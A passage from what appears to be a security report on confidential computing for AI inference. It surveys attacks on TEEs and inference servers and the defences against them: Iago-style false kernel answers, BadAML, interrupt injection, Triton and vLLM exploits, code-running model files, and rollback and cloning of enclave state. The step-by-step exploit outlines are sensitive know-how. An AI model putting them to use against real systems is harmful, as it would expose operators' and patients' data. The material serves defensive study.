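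Their simplest victim is a four-line program that asks for 100 bytes of memory and exits. It calls malloc, a standard library function that hands out memory from a region called the heap. Malloc has to ask the kernel where the heap ends and whether it can grow. On 32-bit Linux, the attack goes like this:

1. Malloc asks where the heap currently ends. The kernel gives an address in the stack, the area where the program keeps the addresses that its functions will return to. The false address is one byte below an address *S* that the attacker has picked.
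2. Malloc asks for more space, and the kernel agrees.
3. Malloc needs a starting address divisible by eight, so it moves the start up one byte to *S* and asks for a little more space to compensate. The kernel answers with an end address *E* that is lower than malloc requested. The library treats this as a refusal but still records *E* as the end of the heap.
4. Malloc reserves *n* bytes for the program and notes how much space is left. It does this by writing the number *E* − *S* − *n* + 1 at the address *S* + *n* + 4.

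For a 100-byte request, *n* is 104, because malloc adds four bytes for its own records. The attacker chooses *S* so that *S* + *n* + 4 is where the stack holds malloc's return address, and chooses *E* so that malloc overwrites it with the address of a library function that reads input. The program jumps to that function, and the kernel supplies input that gives the attacker full control. The attack doesn't breach the memory protection, because the program makes every harmful write itself.

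The malicious kernel needed only about 600 lines of new or changed code. A variant of the attack made a server built on OpenSSL print its private key. Checkoway and Shacham ran these tests on ordinary Linux and did not claim to have broken any particular isolation product. They also turned off the random placement of programs in memory, which normally makes such attacks harder, but a malicious kernel might do the same, since it sets up the process.

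### Malformed answers and plausible lies

A check could have caught the false heap, because its end address was lower than its start. Reshetova and Bilbao call this sort of input malformed. If the receiving code doesn't handle it correctly, the host may gain the kernel's privileges inside the VM. They distinguish malformed input from malicious input, which is well formed but has a value chosen to do harm, such as a false time or predictable data for the random-number generator.

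Checkoway and Shacham also found an attack in which the kernel gives only plausible answers. The Apache web server starts several processes to handle encrypted connections, and each begins with the same random data. To avoid generating identical random numbers, each process mixes in its process ID and the time, which it gets from the kernel. A malicious kernel can record a customer's connection, start a new process, give it the same ID and time as the original process, and replay the recorded packets. The server, as usually configured then, would accept them as a new request, so a payment could go through twice.

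The program can't detect this by checking the process ID alone, because operating systems normally reuse IDs and the number is valid. It needs randomness from a source that the kernel doesn't control.

Even malformed answers can be hard to recognise. Earlier researchers suggested that a small trusted monitor could verify a kernel's answers more easily than it could compute them. Checkoway and Shacham doubted this for complex tasks such as memory management, where the monitor might need to understand all the kernel's methods. For example, a monitor that rejected every overlap between memory regions would also break some legitimate programs.

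### Two surveys of enclave software

Software for SGX enclaves often includes a runtime, a layer that handles traffic between the enclave and the untrusted system. In *A Tale of Two Worlds* (2019), Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues read the source code of eight runtimes, including ones from Intel, Microsoft and Google. Six ran on SGX. They found 35 vulnerabilities of 10 types, with new flaws in every runtime. One type, a general form of the Iago attack, occurs when the enclave fails to check what an outside function returns. The researchers exploited this flaw in four of the eight runtimes.

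Other flaws came from the state of the processor when the enclave starts running. One processor flag controls whether instructions that copy or fill memory work forwards or backwards, and compiled programs rely on it being set to forwards. Intel's runtime did not reset the flag, so an attacker could set it to backwards before entering the enclave. Code meant to blank a new buffer then erased the memory just before it instead, and the enclave copied the buffer, possibly with secrets still in it, to the outside. A runtime written in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, also had flaws.

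In *COIN Attacks* (2020), Khandaker, Cheng and colleagues tested the programs inside enclaves instead of the runtimes. Their tool ran ten open-source SGX projects in an emulator and called the projects' functions in unexpected orders, from several threads at once, and with manipulated inputs. It found 52 vulnerabilities, 42 of them through manipulated inputs. In an SGX version of the mbedTLS encryption library, an attacker could copy out the enclave's entire memory.

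One of the projects, SGX-Reencrypt, refused to use expired keys, but it got both the current time and the expiry date from outside the enclave. An attacker could therefore make an expired key work again by supplying false dates, without sending any malformed data.

Developers have fixed many of these flaws, so the counts are a poor guide to the same software today, but they show that experienced companies repeatedly made such mistakes. The problem continued after the first survey. In *Ramming Enclave Gates*, Van Bulck and Alder later put the total at more than 40 vulnerabilities of 11 types.

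### From system calls to virtual hardware

In a confidential VM, the inference server's system calls go to a Linux kernel that the AI company chose, so malloc doesn't receive false results from an untrusted kernel. But the hypervisor supplies many of the hardware interfaces that the kernel relies on, and it can return false results through them. Intel engineers Reshetova, Lengyel and colleagues write in *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Guest Linux Kernel Hardening Strategy* that TDX cannot by itself protect a VM from attacks through these interfaces.

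Reshetova and Bilbao's threat matrix for the Linux kernel has four entries, shown here with examples from the AI company's server.

| Threat | What the host does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious configuration | Changes the firmware, kernel or start-up options | Starts the kernel with its protections switched off |
| Attacks on device data | Reads, alters or replays data on its way to or from a device | Returns altered data from the disk |
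| Malformed runtime input | Sends input that the kernel cannot handle correctly | Reports a network packet longer than its buffer |
| Malicious runtime input | Sends valid input with a harmful value or at a harmful moment | Sets the clock back so that an expired certificate looks valid |

Attestation can reveal a malicious configuration, but the other three threats arise after that check, while the VM is running. Kleen and Reshetova found that device drivers account for more than 95 per cent of the places where the kernel uses these interfaces.

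**Hardware descriptions.** ACPI tables tell an operating system what hardware it has. They can also contain small programs in a language called AML, which the kernel runs. The host supplies these tables to a virtual machine. *BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) shows that a malicious host can use AML to insert its own code into the kernels of Linux and Windows confidential VMs without affecting attestation. Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* describes the same vulnerability in Contrast, a confidential-computing product in use whose threat model includes a hostile host.

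Intel's reference firmware for TDX measures the ACPI tables, so a changed table should show up in attestation. But Kleen and Reshetova warn that the verifier may not understand what a table makes the kernel do. Their kernel accepts only six tables, but one is large and contains a lot of code, and they left a full examination of it for later.

Software uses the CPUID instruction to find out which features the processor has. A false answer could make the kernel run code that nobody has checked against a hostile host. The TDX module supplies most CPUID values itself, but the hypervisor controls some fields, according to the Linux kernel documentation. Intel's reference kernel now forwards only one narrow range of CPUID queries to the host and returns zero for other values that the TDX module doesn't supply.

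Linux normally collects randomness from the timing of interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and handle an event. The host controls that timing in a VM, so it might be able to predict the VM's encryption keys. A confidential VM running Linux therefore does not start until it has mixed in 256 bits from the processor's own random-number generator. This is a good solution because the customer has to trust the processor anyway.

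The host supplies the VM's private memory, and a TDX VM must accept each page before using it. A hostile host can remove a page that the VM is using and offer it again. If the VM's kernel accepts the page a second time, its contents are replaced with zeros. An encryption key stored there would then be all zeros, which anyone can guess. The kernel prevents this by keeping its own record of the memory it has accepted.

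### Interrupts at the wrong moment

A hypervisor needs to send interrupts to a VM, for example when a network packet arrives or a timer runs out. *Heckler* (2024) exploits the way the code handling an interrupt can change the state of the program it interrupted. Its main example is interrupt 0x80, which Linux programs once used to make system calls. If the hypervisor sends it, the kernel responds as if the program had made a system call and puts a result in one of the program's registers. If that register holds the outcome of a password check at that moment, the interrupt could turn a refusal into an approval.

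In WeSee, another 2024 attack cited by ANSSI, the hypervisor sends a false #VC exception to a VM on AMD SEV-SNP. The processor normally raises this exception when the VM needs the hypervisor's help with an instruction, and the VM's kernel then exchanges data with the hypervisor. A false exception can start that exchange when the VM hasn't asked for help, so the kernel may hand over private values or accept false ones.

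Both attacks send valid signals at moments when they make no sense. The TDX module blocks the hypervisor from sending interrupts 0 to 30, which cover most of the processor's own exceptions. It does not block interrupt 0x80 (128 in decimal), so the kernel must handle that interrupt safely. SGX has a similar problem because its runtimes pass on exceptions and signals that ordinary programs need. *Sigy* (2024) attacks enclaves with false ones. ANSSI reports that most frameworks for running whole applications in enclaves were vulnerable to such signals.

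### What a GPU inference server takes from its host

WhatsApp's private AI service resembles the hospital example. It summarises users' messages on AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA confidential GPUs, and its owner, Meta, is not supposed to be able to read them. The security company Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks reviewing the service before launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

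In two of the issues, attestation did not cover information from the host. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the VM read environment variables, which are settings for programs, from files loaded after the measurement. One variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load extra code into a program when it starts. A Meta insider could have used it to log every message while attestation still succeeded. The ACPI tables were also unmeasured, so a hostile hypervisor could have used them to describe fake devices with access to the VM's private memory.

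Meta now restricts the characters allowed in environment variables and rejects dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD. It also wrote a boot program that verifies the ACPI tables. Before launch, it fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly, and gave reasons for leaving the other eight, which were all of low severity or below.

The AI company's server takes at least the following from its host.

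| Input from the host | Possible effect of a false answer | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, kernel and start-up options | Protections switched off | Attestation |
| Settings and environment variables | Hostile code loaded into the inference server | Measurement or strict checks |
| ACPI tables | Hostile code in the kernel | Measurement and limits on AML |
| CPUID values | Use of unchecked kernel code | Values supplied by trusted firmware |
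| PCI configuration, which describes attached devices | Overlapping memory regions or a false GPU | Driver checks and GPU attestation |
| GPU traffic and queue pointers | Repeated, skipped or reordered commands | Encryption, authentication tags and message counters |
| Disk contents, including the encrypted weights | Altered weights or programs | Encryption with integrity checks |
| Network traffic | Altered records or answers | Encrypted connections that end inside the VM |
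| Date and time | Expired certificates and keys accepted | Authenticated time server |
| Interrupts | Changed program state | Blocked interrupt numbers and careful handlers |

### Defences and their gaps

Checkoway and Shacham concluded that software for untrusted systems should be small and purpose-built. A GPU server cannot follow that advice fully, but it can make fewer requests to its host. Intel's reference kernel blocks all drivers except those on a permitted list, but a blocked driver's initialisation code can still run. In Linux 5.15, Kleen and Reshetova counted 198 such initialisation functions, with 5,198 places that could take in hostile data. The kernel therefore also filters the channels that this code could use. A single start-up option turns off the driver filter, so the hospital's client has to check that option during attestation.

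AML needs a different restriction because VMs cannot easily do without ACPI. Takekoshi and colleagues built a sandbox that lets AML use only unencrypted memory, which the host can read anyway. It worked on 18 types of confidential VM from cloud providers. According to the slides for *BadAML*, each AML memory access takes 14.7 per cent longer on Linux and 75.8 per cent longer on Windows with the sandbox, but AML makes few such accesses, mostly during boot. Privasys' *[PATCH] ACPI* (2026) proposes a similar restriction for the Linux kernel.

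Data from the host often arrives in shared memory, where the host can change it at any time. If a driver reads a packet's length to check it, then reads it again to copy the packet, the host can substitute a larger number between the two reads. The driver should copy the length into private memory once, then check and use only that copy. Linux's standard drivers for virtual devices have moved one of their main lists into private memory for this reason. Copying first ensures that the driver uses the same value it checked, but that value may still be false.

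Intel's engineers hardened the permitted drivers by reviewing them by hand and fuzzing them, which means feeding them random or damaged input to see what breaks. They covered only a few virtual devices, such as disks and network cards, and only some of their operating modes. Fuzzing also can't show that no bugs remain. A GPU server also needs NVIDIA's much more complex driver, and Kleen and Reshetova say any driver added to the permitted list needs the same hardening.

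When the VM's kernel detects an attack, the safest response is usually to stop. Stopping the whole VM partly depends on the host, because the virtual processor that detects the attack must signal the others to stop, and the host may not deliver the signal.

**Encrypted storage and network connections.** Encryption with integrity checks protects data on the disk and network even when the devices that carry it are untrusted. However, it does not show whether a file is the latest version or an older authentic one. The encryption software may also have flaws. Trail of Bits' *trusted execution environment* page reports vulnerabilities in confidential systems that used LUKS2, a common format for encrypted disks, which let someone with access to the disk read and change its contents. Some channels are not encrypted. The host can read everything a VM prints to its virtual console, including any patient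 record quoted in an error message.

**Trusted time.** The TDX module guarantees that the VM's internal counter never runs backwards, but the counter does not give the date. Kleen and Reshetova recommend getting the date from a remote server that authenticates its answers. The host carries those answers and can delay them, so the VM can time each exchange with its own counter and reject replies that take too long. The time in a fresh reply is no older than the duration of the exchange. If no acceptable reply arrives, the VM must either stop or use the host's clock, which Kleen and Reshetova consider a potential security threat.

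## Bugs in the code running inside the protected environment

The host can trigger a bug inside a TEE by giving false answers, and anyone who can send the model a request may be able to trigger one too. Isolation blocks outside access and attestation identifies the code, but neither makes the code correct. Attestation can show that the measurement equals H(*P*), where *P* is the approved program and H is the hash function. A faulty program also has a hash, so a match doesn't show that *P* keeps one hospital's records from another.

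The Confidential Computing Consortium says that confidential computing does not protect against flaws in the guest operating system, its utilities or the workload. ANSSI gives weak passwords and SQL injection (inserting database commands into ordinary input) as examples of problems that the technology does nothing to solve.

A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write outside the memory meant for the task, which an attacker can often use to take over the program. With a logic bug, the program runs as written, but a rule is wrong or missing. For example, the hospital's inference server might copy prompts to a log outside the VM, show one customer's summaries to another, or leave a debugging page open. Loading a model is a separate risk because some model file formats can carry code along with the weights.

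Developers who choose a TEE don't necessarily write secure code for it. *What You Trust Is Insecure* (Niu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined 241 open-source projects that use SGX or TrustZone, an older Arm technology, and found insecure practices in 61 of them (25 per cent), such as secrets written into the source code and missing input checks. The sample contained no confidential VMs, so the rate may not hold for GPU servers.

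### Two ways to take over an inference server

Triton, from NVIDIA, and the open-source vLLM are popular inference servers. Triton lets a client pass data through shared memory, which avoids sending large inputs over the network. It also has a private shared region for its own processes. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, from a cloud-security company, describes how an attacker without an account could get into the private region:

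1. The attacker sends a very large request. Triton rejects it with an error message that includes the private region's full name.
2. The attacker asks Triton to use the region with that name for the attacker's own data. Triton does not check who owns it.
3. Ordinary inference requests can now read and write Triton's private memory, including pointers and internal messages. Corrupting these can give the attacker control of the server.

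The first two steps exploit logic bugs, and the third turns them into memory corruption. Wiz reported the problem in May 2025, and NVIDIA released a fix that August.

The vLLM attack starts with a link to a malicious video. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), an error message reveals a memory address, which defeats the random placement of programs in memory. A flaw in the JPEG 2000 image decoder then lets the attacker write past the end of a buffer and run commands on the server. vLLM requires no login by default, and the attack could also work on servers that require an access key. Only servers running video models were vulnerable, and vLLM 0.14.1 fixed the problem.

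### What the attacker would gain inside a TEE

If the AI company's server had one of these bugs and ran in a confidential VM, the malicious request would stay encrypted until it reached the VM, so the operator's network filters could not inspect it. Once the faulty code had processed the request, the attacker would be operating inside the VM, where memory encryption does not hide the data.

| Asset | Hostile operator with no bug to exploit | Attacker who controls the inference server |
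|---|---|---|
| Weights in use | Ciphertext outside the chips | Can copy them |
| Records and answers | Ciphertext | Can read them and alter the answers |
| Model key | Out of reach | Readable if it is still in memory that the server can access |
| Attestation reports | Can relay or withhold them | Can request new ones with administrator rights in the VM |
| The processor's signing key | Out of reach | Out of reach |

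An attacker with administrator rights in the VM could request a new attestation report for their own encryption key, because AMD lets the VM choose which key a report certifies. The hospital's client would then see a genuine report with the approved measurement and encrypt its records with the attacker's key.

The operator can also exploit such bugs. An administrator who cannot read the VM's memory may still be able to connect to the server as an ordinary client. If the server accepts requests from anyone, the administrator can use the video link or the Triton requests to break into the VM without attacking the hardware.

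### Model files that run code

Developers often download models from public repositories, and some models come with their own Python code. vLLM has a setting that is supposed to stop it from running such code, but several flaws have made the setting unreliable.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) describes a flaw that let a model's configuration run commands on the machine that loaded it. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) describes how vLLM ran a repository's Python modules at startup without checking the setting that permits this. Two of vLLM's own model files were later found to have that permission permanently switched on. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* calls this an incomplete fix of the first two flaws, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* lists version 0.18.0 as the fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (June 2026) describes a security check that did not run in Python's optimised mode because programmers had written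 it as an "assert" statement, which that mode skips.

These flaws are hard for an outsider to use against the AI company if its server loads only the company's own weights and verifies them first. They are more useful to an insider who can replace the model files. The launch measurement does not cover files that the VM fetches after launch, so the hospital needs to know whether the measured code checks those files and what it checks them against.

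### The Trail of Bits review of WhatsApp

The unmeasured settings and ACPI tables in WhatsApp's private AI service were problems with input from the host, but most of the other findings in the Trail of Bits review concern different mistakes. Six consultants did the main work in February 2025, with two weeks of effort on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. In *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) listed eight high-severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational findings. They found no sign that Meta could see users' data during processing or kept it afterwards.

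One high-severity finding was that the AI servers did not verify their GPUs' attestation. The VM now runs NVIDIA's checking tool before it starts the main service. Another high-severity finding involved the public log of approved VM images, which Cloudflare maintains. WhatsApp's app required proof that an image was in a log but did not check which log, so a Meta engineer could have registered a malicious image in an unmonitored test log and sent users to it. The app now accepts only logs on a trusted list.

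Two lesser findings were more dangerous together. The servers loaded their models from pickle files, a Python format that can run arbitrary code when a program opens it. Meta also published a digest of each set of model files so that reviewers could confirm what the servers used. For two files *a* and *b*, in order of filename, the digest was

SHA256(SHA256(*a*) | SHA256(*b*))

where | joins the two hashes. The filenames themselves were not in the calculation. An engineer could therefore hide a malicious file under a name that the server ignored, wait for the reviewers to pass over it, and then rename the files so that the server loaded it as the model. The digest would stay the same as long as the files kept their order.

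Meta removed the pickle loading by moving to vLLM, which Hess and colleagues say cannot load models from pickle files. Meta left the digest unchanged, arguing that the files could no longer introduce code. This is reasonable only if the loader has no other way to run code from a model, and the later vLLM flaws show that this can be difficult to guarantee.

Meta had fully fixed six of the eight high-severity findings by the end of the review and partly fixed the other two, which concerned rebuilding the VM images from source and tying attestation to Meta's own machines. The consultants classed none of the 28 findings as memory corruption, but such bugs are most likely in the open-source inference software, which they did not analyse comprehensively, and in NVIDIA's drivers, which they did not review.

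### Memory errors inside enclaves

SGX enclaves contain much less code than a GPU server, but researchers have still found exploitable memory errors in them. *TeeRex* (Cloosters, Rodler and Davi, 2020) presents a tool that searches an enclave's possible execution paths for dangerous uses of memory. The tool found vulnerabilities in enclaves from Intel, Baidu and WolfSSL, and in fingerprint software on popular laptops. The researchers' exploits took control of the enclaves' execution, which bypassed all of SGX's guarantees.

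Many of the errors involved pointers, values that give the location of data in memory. An enclave shares its address space with an untrusted host program, which can pass it a structure containing pointers. Intel's development kit copies the structure into the enclave but does not check the pointers inside. If the enclave's programmer forgets to check them, the host can supply a pointer to the enclave's private memory and make the enclave overwrite its own data.

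Return-oriented programming lets an attacker exploit an enclave without loading new code. The attacker corrupts the addresses that a program jumps to, so that it runs fragments of its existing code in a harmful order. Encrypting the enclave's code makes suitable fragments harder to find, but Cloosters and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers found them by running an enclave repeatedly and watching its memory accesses.

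### Why the measurement still looks valid

Even with a fresh challenge, a new attestation report repeats the measurement taken at launch. It shows that the VM is running now and that it started from the approved image, but not whether an attacker has since taken over the inference server.

Hashing the program again would not reliably detect an attack. A return-oriented attack leaves the code unchanged, so its hash would match. The rest of memory changes with every request, so it has no single correct hash. ANSSI also notes that a TEE can gain new memory pages after startup that the measurement does not cover. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Road to Trust* that the guest operating system in a confidential VM can create and run any code, so an attacker who controls it can tamper with every application. Their design puts sensitive code in a separate enclave within the VM, which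 protects it from the guest operating system but not from its own bugs.

*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) describes measuring an application while it runs. The measuring code sits in a protected area that the application should not be able to change, even if an attacker controls the application. But services in that area must check the application's input correctly, so some code has to be free of exploitable bugs.

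Launch measurements become useful again once someone discovers the bug. The Consortium points out that customers can then block every VM whose measurement matches a vulnerable version. This protects future requests, but not records that an attacker has already taken.

### Isolation also blinds the defenders

On an ordinary server, a security team can look for an intruder by examining memory or tracing the processor's activity from outside. A TEE that keeps the operator from spying also blocks these methods. Toffalini, Payer and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Provenance Analysis for SGX Enclaves*, built a monitor to restore some of this visibility. Before each critical jump, the enclave sends the destination to a second enclave on another machine, which compares it with a model of the program's normal behaviour.

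An intruder might try to rewrite the reports already sent. To prevent this, the enclave encrypts each report with a key *K* and then replaces *K* with its hash, H(*K*). Hashes are impractical to reverse, so someone who steals the current key can't work out the earlier ones. The monitor detected SnakeGX, malware designed for enclaves, and raised no false alarms in normal use.

The method had a median overhead of 3.9 times in small tests, and a PostgreSQL database ran 1.6 times slower on average. It also requires the enclave's source code, which would rule out NVIDIA's closed CUDA software on the hospital's server.

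Simpler logging is also difficult because a detailed log may contain patient data. The Consortium restricts logs and usage data at its highest level of adoption and acknowledges that this may make a service harder to keep available. The AI company therefore has to choose which event records can leave the VM before it knows what an attack will look like.

### Remedies and their limits

**Memory-safe languages.** Rust prevents many memory errors, but the compiler does not guarantee memory safety in sections that programmers mark as "unsafe". *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) cites a collection of more than 900 known vulnerabilities in public Rust code. One of the enclaves that Cloosters and colleagues broke was written in Rust. It was vulnerable because data from the host arrives without Rust's guarantees. A memory-safe language would also not have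 prevented the error in vLLM's trust setting, which was a logic error in Python.

Leaving unneeded software out of the image removes any bugs in that software. A server that summarises text, for example, does not need a video decoder. Removing shells and remote logins, as at the Consortium's third level of adoption, leaves an intruder with fewer tools. This does not stop an attacker who already controls the inference server, since that program has access to the weights and records.

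**Reproducible builds** let reviewers work from source code instead of a compiled image. Hess and colleagues describe how a Meta engineer could have altered the boot program to check only the first 4 bytes of the kernel's 32-byte hash, and later searched for a malicious file that matched those 4 bytes. Reviewers would have been unlikely to notice such a change in a compiled program. Meta has since automated its builds and published more source code, but outsiders still could not fully reproduce the images when the review ended. Bugs can also go unnoticed in public source code. vLLM's source was public throughout, and the video flaw remained from version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1.

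A public log makes it harder to give one customer a secretly altered program, because researchers can see every approved image. WhatsApp's design accepts that malicious code may run for a while, provided that someone is likely to discover it eventually, but that could be too late for a hospital. An insider could also bring back an old image with a known bug. Meta now limits this risk by making its log proofs for VM images expire after three weeks, though a buggy image can still be used after a fix until its proof expires.

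**Outside review.** NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers a second review of the same WhatsApp service. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 vulnerabilities in that review, for a total of 49 across the two, though some may overlap. NCC Group (2025) cautions that "no such review could ever be exhaustive", even with more time. A review also covers only the version that the reviewers saw, and each change to the code produces an unreviewed version with a new measurement.

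Companies can do some of this work themselves between reviews. Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, which means breaking a component on purpose and checking that the system refuses to continue. In WhatsApp's service, the main program would start even if the check on the model files failed. Trail of Bits found this by changing one file and restarting the server.

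## Restoring old state and running duplicate copies

Even a program with no bugs can go wrong if it restarts with out-of-date information. A TEE loses its memory when it stops or crashes, so the program has to save anything it needs later to storage that the host controls. The processor's protections do not cover these stored files. They aim to keep running memory up to date, although DDRop can defeat them.

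*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues) calls the missing guarantee state continuity. A program's state is the stored information that affects what it does next. State continuity requires that an attacker cannot force the program into an invalid state, or into a valid state by a step the program would not take. It also requires that the program can continue after a crash.

### An old file and a second copy

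An SGX enclave protects its stored state by sealing it, which means encrypting and authenticating it with a key that depends on the processor and the enclave's code. Suppose a service starts in state *s*₀, receives the inputs *i*₁ and *i*₂, and computes each new state with a function *f*. In the notation of Wilde, Gruel and colleagues (2024), in *The Forking Way*, the service should move through

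*s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀, *i*₁) and *s*₂ = *f*(*s*₁, *i*₂)

In a rollback attack, the host waits until the service has saved *s*₁, then restarts it with the file that contains *s*₀. The service moves to *f*(*s*₀, *i*₂), as if *i*₁ had never arrived. In a forking attack by cloning, the host starts a second copy of the service from *s*₀ and sends *i*₁ to one copy and *i*₂ to the other. Each client sees a believable history that leaves out the other client's requests.

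Encryption and signatures detect neither attack, because the service itself produced the old file and its authentication tag is still valid. While running, the service could detect a swapped file by keeping a hash of the latest one in memory, but a crash erases the hash. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains that after a restart, a program cannot distinguish a rollback from an ordinary crash.

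Attestation does not expose a clone either, since both copies have the same measurement. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel acknowledges SGX cannot distinguish enclaves that run the same code on the same machine. The copies also share a sealing key, so each can decrypt the data the other has saved.

SGX clones must run on the same processor to share that key. A confidential VM that gets its disk key from a key-release service may not have this restriction, because the service could release the key to every VM with the approved measurement. To detect either attack, the program needs a record of its latest state that survives a restart and that the host cannot rewind.

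### A privacy limit that refills

Parno and colleagues built a program called DiffPriv that answers statistical questions about an encrypted database, such as patients' average white blood cell count. It adds random noise so that the answers reveal little about any one person. Differential privacy measures the possible leak with a number *ε*. For any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of answers *A*, the noisy program *M* must satisfy

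Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *A*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *A*]

Under the basic composition rule, the costs of separate queries add up. Suppose the hospital allows 10 queries at a cost of 0.1 each, for a total of 1, and the service keeps the count on disk. An operator who wants to learn more can save the file while the count is zero, use all 10 queries, crash the service and restore the file. After *r* rollbacks, the service has answered up to 10(*r* + 1) queries, and basic composition bounds the privacy loss only by

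0.1 × 10(*r* + 1) = *r* + 1

Nine rollbacks give the operator 100 answers instead of 10 and raise the bound on privacy loss from 1 to 10. One patient's record could then change the probability of a set of answers by a factor of up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) instead of e¹ (about 2.7). The actual leak may be smaller, but if the operator asks the same question each time, averaging 100 answers instead of 10 cuts the noise by a factor of about three.

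This calculation assumes that the service generates new noise after every restart. If it restores the state of its random-number generator along with the count, the operator can ask for a total over all patients, roll back the service, and ask for the total without one patient. Both answers contain the same noise, so subtracting one from the other gives that patient's value exactly. Cloning helps the operator just as much, because each copy starts with a full allowance.

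### What an AI service has to remember

The hospital's summarising model needs very little memory of this kind. If its weights never change and it handles each request separately, an attacker has no earlier state worth restoring. Wilde and colleagues call such programs stateless and note that they resist rollback by design. Cloning can still matter if the output is random, because an attacker can run several copies and keep the result they prefer. The operator can't read the hospital's encrypted summaries, so it would gain little from doing this.

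The risk grows when the AI company adds features that depend on past events. For example, the company may limit each customer's queries because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train an imitation. A customer who works with the operator could reset the count. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) describes the same problem for the messaging service Signal, which lets users recover encryption keys with a short PIN and limits wrong guesses. Without rollback protection, a hostile cloud provider could make some guesses, crash the service, restore the counter and guess again. A daily limit also depends on the date, which the host can falsify.

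Rollback can also restore model weights that the AI company has withdrawn. Suppose the company finds that one version of its weights gives dangerous advice and records on the VM's disk that the version is no longer allowed. An older copy of the disk would contain the bad weights without the ban. *CRISP* (2024) lists reversed access revocations among the dangers of rollback. The company can block the withdrawn weights by having the key-release service refuse to release their key, provided the VM must request the key after every restart.

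AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks with other software, often store information between tasks. A hospital agent might record that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and an older copy of its memory would lack that warning. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that encrypts agents' long-term memory and keeps a tamper-evident log of their actions. The paper requires the log to be fresh as well as intact. If each log entry includes the hash of the previous one, a verifier can detect a deletion from the middle, but last week's complete log would still pass that check. The operator could restore that old log to hide everything the agent has done since.

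### Counters and the crash problem

A monotonic counter is a number in protected hardware that can only go up. Before the program saves its state, it raises the counter to *n* and includes *n* in the encrypted file. After a restart, it rejects the file if the number inside is lower than the counter.

*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) measured the counters that Intel once offered for SGX. Each update took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the machine model, and the counter memory wore out after 1.05 million writes, or about three days at four updates a second. Reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing the BIOS battery deleted all the counters. Briongos and colleagues report that hardware counters are not available for SGX in the cloud. A counter in a cloud provider's virtual TPM would not help if the hypervisor controls that TPM.

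Counters can also turn a crash into a permanent outage. If the machine crashes after the counter reaches *n* but before the new file is on disk, the newest available file contains *n* − 1. The program will then reject every available file.

Memoir solves this by storing a summary of the program's whole history in a small protected memory inside a TPM chip. If *r*ₙ is the program's *n*th request, the summary is

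*H*ₙ = Hash(*H*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ)

where ‖ joins the two values. Each request goes through four steps:

1. The untrusted software saves the request and the latest encrypted state to disk.
2. The protected program checks that the state matches the summary in the TPM.
3. It updates the summary to include the new request.
4. It carries out the request and returns the answer with the new encrypted state.

After a crash, the host can resubmit the previous state and the last request. The summary of recorded requests shows whether the request is the same one, and the program must be deterministic so that repeating it reveals nothing new. The program must also record each request before processing it. Otherwise, if wrong passwords took longer to process, an attacker could cut the power when a guess ran too long, before the program had recorded it, and try another.

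Memoir's rollback protection added 76 milliseconds to each request, 43 for writing to disk and 33 for writing to the TPM. The TPM's memory was expected to last only about 100,000 writes, so one request a second would wear it out in less than 28 hours. A second version writes to this memory only twice per boot and saves 17 milliseconds per request, but it needs a backup power supply. Memoir does not support programs that work on several requests at once, so it can't be used for a busy inference server, though it would suit a small program that only counts the server's queries.

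### Clones that get past the counter

If a program checks its counter only after a restart, it will not detect a second copy that started from the same state. Briongos and colleagues examined the designs of 72 SGX applications and found 14 open to cloning. Three of these used counters that protected them against rollback. Nine of the 14 databases and similar stores were vulnerable, the highest proportion of any category. None of the seven machine-learning systems was open to cloning.

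BI-SGX, a system for analysing private biological data, shows how cloning can defeat a counter. It originally stored encrypted data under index numbers that were not part of the encrypted content, so the host could return the wrong item. Jangid, Chen and colleagues, in *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs*, argue that SGX leaves state continuity to developers, who find it hard to implement and check. They reported the BI-SGX flaw and proposed encrypting each item together with an index taken from a counter. Briongos and colleagues then described an attack on the corrected design:

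1. The host starts two copies and gives them different data.
2. It lets both copies raise the counter before either reads it, so the value goes from *m* to *m* + 2.
3. Both copies read *m* + 2 and encrypt their data under that index.

The host now has two valid items for one index and can choose which to return. To prevent this, the increment and the read would have to be a single step that no other copy can interrupt.

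Cloning can also expose who sent a request. Some services pass many users' requests through one enclave so that an observer cannot tell who asked what. If the host gives each user a separate clone, every request that leaves a clone must come from the one user assigned to it.

The study behind these figures covered designs, many of them academic proposals, and excluded 55 other projects that lacked proper documentation. The rate may differ for confidential VMs. But products in use have had the same problem. Wilde and colleagues reviewed 29 blockchain systems that use TEEs and found new cloning attacks on three production systems, Ten, Phala and Secret Network. On Phala, an operator could run two copies of a contract under one address and answer queries from the outdated copy. The researchers reported the flaws to the developers.

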